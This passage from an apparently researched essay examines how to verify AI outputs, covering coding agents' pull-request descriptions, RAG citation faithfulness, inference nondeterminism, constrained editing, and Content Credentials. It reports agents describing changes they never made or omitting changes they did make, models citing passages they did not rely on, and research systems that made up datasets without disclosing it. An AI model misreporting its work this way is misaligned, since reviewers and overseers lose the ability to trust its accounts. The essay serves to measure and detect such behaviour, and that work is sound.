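Coding agents provide many such logs. They submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a description for the reviewer. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They used a formula to score how well each description matched the change, for instance by checking whether an agent that mentioned tests had edited any test files. The formula flagged 1.7% of the pull requests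 as highly inconsistent.

The true rate is probably higher. On 600 human-labelled requests, the formula caught only 55% of the inconsistent ones, and 74% of its flags were correct. If it did equally well on the full set, about 2.4% were inconsistent, not counting descriptions that were only partly wrong.

Among 432 descriptions that people judged partly or wholly wrong, 45% claimed changes the agent had not made and 22% left out significant changes it had made. GitHub Copilot's mismatches were mostly false claims, and reviewers accepted only 8 of its 234 flagged requests. Cursor's were mostly omissions, and reviewers accepted 21 of its 31 flagged requests, nearly the same share as for its other requests. Reviewers may therefore find false claims easier to spot than omissions, but the Cursor sample is small, so this is weak evidence.

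*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more favourable result. On one measure of similarity in meaning, agents' descriptions scored 0.94 against the code they described, compared with 0.93 for human programmers. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a description that covers ten changes and omits an eleventh will still be very similar to the code.

For edits, a program can compare the two versions and list the changes, so a developer needs the model only to explain why it made them. This doesn't work for a summary, because nearly every word differs from the source. A useful record for a summary links each claim to the passage it came from.

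### Citations the model did not rely on

Many systems already provide such links. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches for relevant documents, and a model answers from them and cites them. Testers usually check whether the cited passage supports the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that this check doesn't show where the claim came from. A model can write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for a passage that agrees, which they call post-rationalization. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and causally influenced it.

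To look for post-rationalization, the researchers had Command R+, a model built for this kind of task, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage that the model had not cited for that statement, and asked again. A model that relies on the passages' content should ignore the added phrase. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but had not been cited before, and 55% when it had already been cited for something else.

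The 55% is doubtful, because the model might have cited those passages again anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the missing control, a run without the planted words. In the control runs on their own data, passages already cited for another sentence were cited again every time. Planting the words lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%. This objection does not apply to relevant passages that the model had not cited for the claim, because their control rate is zero.

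For those passages, Khan and Bhuyan got much lower rates with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and for 3% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly cited the article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, it cited the episode instead. They counted every claim, whereas the earlier test counted only answers that repeated the phrase, which may explain part of the gap.

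They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None of the three cited more faithfully overall, and one did slightly worse. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely.

I would read these rates as evidence of careless matching, not as a count of false citations.

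The planted words change the passage, so a switch shows that the model can choose a citation by word overlap, but it doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that settling this would require examining the model's internal states. For this reason, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies how models generate citations, and it notes that people usually assume, without checking, that a cited document influenced the text.

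A developer should check whether the model relied on the source, even though a reader of one summary may only need the cited passage to support the claim. A model that relies on its training data instead will fail when the source contradicts that data. A direct test is to alter the source and check whether the summary changes to match. If the tester changes the number of injured on the first coach from 12 to 13, the total in the summary should change from 27 to 28. The tester should measure the share of altered facts that the summary reproduces, and include facts that are likely to be in the training data, such as the name of a real hospital.

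A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it produced its output. Wallat and colleagues cite research showing that models rely heavily on their written steps for some tasks, but for others write them after reaching an answer. According to Khan and Bhuyan, a 2025 study called VERITAS found that the reasoning of two search agents did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers. The surrounding software should therefore keep the record, because it can log the exact text that went into the model and the text that came out.

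### Running the model twice

SWGDE describes the purpose of image processing as changing images in a "controlled, predictable, and repeatable manner". Language models often don't work this way, because they normally pick each token at random from a list of likely ones. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token, which should produce the same text every time.

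Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which a Qwen3 model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The test produced 80 different texts in total, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

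The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, so a user's summary can depend on how busy the server was.

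Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of operations stays the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. But a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55 with the first version and 42 with an improved one.

Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a faster version for SGLang, a program for running models. In its tests, 50 runs produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in the new mode. The new mode was 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a further drawback on shared servers, where a single request that needs repeatable output can force the whole batch through the slower calculations. In one test, this cut throughput by 56%.

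*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines a cause other than batch size. Output can differ when a server reuses stored calculations from an earlier request, even if it handles requests one at a time. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. A validation result therefore applies to a specific combination of model, prompt and serving software, and a developer who replaces any of them should repeat the test.

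Identical wording is a stricter requirement than most summaries need. In the Feynman test, the chance that two runs would match exactly was at most about 8%. They would use the same words for his birthplace 98% of the time, and both versions are true because Queens is part of New York City. SWGDE's own condition is that another examiner can extract "comparable information". For the emergency office, a tester could summarize each of 300 reports twice and count the pairs that differ about the location, the injured or the road. Finding none would suggest that such differences occur in fewer than about 1% of pairs.

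If two runs on the same source disagree about the number of injured, at least one is wrong or incomplete, so repeated runs can reveal errors without human labels. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the number is right, since a system could produce it by storing its first answer and returning it again.

### Limiting what the model can change

A developer can also build the process so that some errors become impossible or easier to find. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) does this for summaries. The model first selects passages from the source, then groups those that belong in the same sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group. For the coach report, it might select "12 people on the first coach" and "15 on the second" and write "The crash injured 27 people". The sources for each sentence are recorded before the model writes it, so the model doesn't need to search for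 a citation afterwards.

*GenerationPrograms* (2025) divides the writing into named operations that compress a sentence, paraphrase it, or fuse several into one. If "may reopen" has become "will reopen", a reviewer can find the operation that dropped the "may". But a model still carries out each operation, and only its instructions require it to keep the meaning. Selecting passages first does not prevent omissions either. If the model doesn't select the passage about the primary school, no later step will restore it, although a program can check the selected passages against a list of required facts.

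Quotations allow a stronger guarantee. If the model gives the position of a passage and software copies the words from the source, the quotation can't contain a word the speaker did not say, though it may still be misleading out of context.

The same idea works for edits, where the model specifies only what to change and a program copies the rest. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) compared several formats for the model's instructions on 97 edits with known correct results. Find-and-replace instructions failed on 11 because the target text occurred more than once. In a lease, for example, "30 days" might appear in both the payment clause and the notice clause. Patches with line numbers avoided this problem but used 17–64% more tokens than the paper's own method, which copies spans of the original.

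Models also make mistakes when they write patches. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) tested 83 small changes to configuration files, such as changing how many copies of a program run, running each test five times. The table gives the share of correct results.

| Method | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model rewrites the whole file | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| The model writes a patch, and a strict program applies it | 3.6% | 1.2% |
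| A program changes one named field | 100% | 100% |

Most of the rejected patches had the right content but the wrong line numbers. A more tolerant program applied 96% of Sonnet's patches, but 14% of those went wrong without an error message. A third program located the text by its content and rejected ambiguous cases. It got 67.5% right and misapplied none, which makes it safer for an unsupervised system. Sonnet's full rewrites were usually correct, but on six of the 83 tasks they succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

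The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the program received the correct field and value, while the models had to work from a description in words. The result shows that software can reliably replace a known value, but not that a model would identify the right value. About 80 of the 83 tasks involved the same file, so the 415 runs are a narrow validation.

Yang (2026), in *PatchWrite*, tested a model that had to choose the edit itself. The model received short scientific papers with a planted fault and could replace one block of up to 40 lines. Software accepted the edit only if the document still compiled and every citation and experimental number appeared on an approved list. The software accepted 144 of 192 attempts, and 135 of those fixed the fault.

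Almost all the failures occurred because the model tried to delete a faulty line by replacing it with nothing, which the format did not allow. After Yang told it to turn such lines into hidden comments, the software accepted all 192 edits. The number of faults fixed rose from 135 to 163, but the share of accepted edits that fixed the fault fell from 94% to 85%, so a report that gave only the percentages would make an improvement look like a decline.

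The checks missed some errors. In the first run, only 94% of accepted edits kept an unrelated sentence about the system's "12 layers". Like exact matching, checking numbers against an approved list also misses swapped figures.

Restricting a model to edits makes it less effective when much of the text needs work. *Reviser* (2026) compared models trained on the same data either to edit a draft or to rewrite it. The editing models scored higher on a mixed set of tasks, mainly because the rewriting models changed text they should have kept when asked to make biased sentences neutral. On those sentences, returning the input unchanged scored higher than either approach. The rewriting models were better at correcting grammar.

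*To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) argues that scattered fragments of code are unnatural for a model to write and often make its edits less accurate. It proposes replacing a complete block or function instead, which gives the model more context but exposes more text to accidental changes.

Supplying tools without such limits may not help, since a model that can overwrite a whole file can damage all of it. In the round-trip tests, Laban and colleagues found that all four models they tried, including GPT-5.4, did worse with basic tools. The models lost an average of six percentage points and used two to five times as many input tokens.

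### What Content Credentials can prove

A log is of little use if someone can change it later. Content Credentials address this for pictures, video and other files by attaching a signed record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard and published version 2.3, *Content Credentials* (2026), in January 2026.

The record consists of "assertions", statements about the file such as what device captured it and how it was edited. According to C2PA's *Implementation Guidance*, every standard record must include at least one assertion about actions, to show whether someone created the file or opened an existing one for editing. For new content, the record must also give the type of source, which distinguishes a photograph from a picture made by generative AI.

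*Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature normally comes from the company whose software or hardware made the record. It also describes an optional addition that lets a person or organization prove their identity and state their role.

Software can check that the record belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering. C2PA's principles rule out judging whether the history it describes is good or bad. A valid record therefore leaves several things unproven:

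- **The statements may be false.** A signature shows who issued a statement, and a faulty program can sign a wrong one.
- **The list may be too vague.** A record for the police photograph of the stolen bass could truthfully report an edit with AI without mentioning that the tool had changed the logo.
- **The scene may be fake.** A camera that photographs a generated picture on a screen can correctly record that it took a photograph.
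- **The record may be missing for innocent reasons.** A screenshot of a signed picture does not carry the original record.

Content Credentials make a log harder to falsify, but the log can still be incomplete. They could also carry the machine-readable mark that Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires. The program that displays the file determines whether a reader sees that mark, so a tester should open the copies that readers receive.

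### Comparing the two kinds of test

To find out whether output tests or process tests catch more misleading outputs, a researcher has to run both on the same outputs. The study could work like this:

1. Collect outputs from real use, with their sources and logs.
2. Have two people judge whether each output would mislead its intended reader. They see the source but not the log or the test results.
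3. Run both tests on every output, with pass levels fixed in advance.
4. Count separately how the tests overlap on misleading outputs and on sound ones.

The judges must not see the log, because a suspicious entry could influence their verdict and make the process test look better than it is.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are misleading. An output rule, such as the ban on new numbers, rejects 300 outputs, including 80 of the misleading ones. A process test, such as a check for unlogged changes, rejects 150, including 50 of the misleading ones.

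| Reject an output if | Misleading outputs caught | Misleading outputs missed | Sound outputs rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output rule rejects it | 80 | 20 | 220 | 27% |
| The process test rejects it | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Either rejects it | 90 | 10 | 296 | 23% |
| Both reject it | 40 | 60 | 24 | 62% |

The last two rows assume that the tests are independent within each group. The output rule catches 80% of the misleading outputs, so it should catch 80% of the 50 that the process test catches, which is 40. Together the tests catch 80 + 50 − 40 = 90. Among the 900 sound outputs, the expected overlap is 220 × 100 / 900, or about 24, so together the tests reject about 220 + 100 − 24 = 296.

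Under this assumption, adding the process test to the output rule catches 10 more misleading outputs but also rejects 76 more sound ones. That may be worthwhile for the emergency office, if a person can review each rejected summary in a minute, but not for a phone's photo editor.

The real overlap could be quite different. If the output rule already catches all 50 misleading outputs the process test catches, the process test adds nothing. If the overlap is as small as possible, the two tests together catch all 100. Together they could reject anywhere from 220 to 320 sound outputs. Separate studies of each test can't narrow these ranges, which is the main reason to run both on the same outputs.

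A hundred misleading outputs are enough to show a large difference. With the overlap assumed here, the output rule's lead of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. If only 1% of outputs were misleading, the researcher would need 10,000 outputs in total for the same precision. Planting errors would take less work, but the planted errors might be easier to catch than real ones.

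The design counts some useful warnings as false alarms. Suppose a model ignores the report and guesses from memory that the road is closed, and the road happens to be closed. Because the summary is sound, the design counts a process test's rejection of it as an error, even though the same habit will eventually produce a false summary. The researcher could check for this by altering the sources of rejected outputs and running the system again.

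The closest study concerns AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for methodological flaws, such as choosing which experiments to report based on their results on the test data. With only the finished paper, the model was right in 51% of cases, which is about chance if half the cases were flawed. With the logs and code as well, it was right in 74%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws caught with the share of flags that were right, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

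If half of the cases were flawed, those scores imply that the model missed about 55% of the flaws when it had only the paper and 22% when it also had the logs and code. It would have wrongly flagged about 43% of the sound cases with the paper alone and 30% with the additional material, which seems to have reduced both kinds of error.

The logs helped because both research systems that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the data they received, without mentioning it in the finished paper.

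These flaws mostly concern how the systems made their choices, so testing for them favours process evidence. Anyone who has the source can see the error when a summary changes "may reopen" to "will reopen", so logs would probably add less there. The study compared the paper alone with the paper plus logs and code, but didn't test how well an auditor would do with the logs alone. A study of summaries could add that as a third condition.
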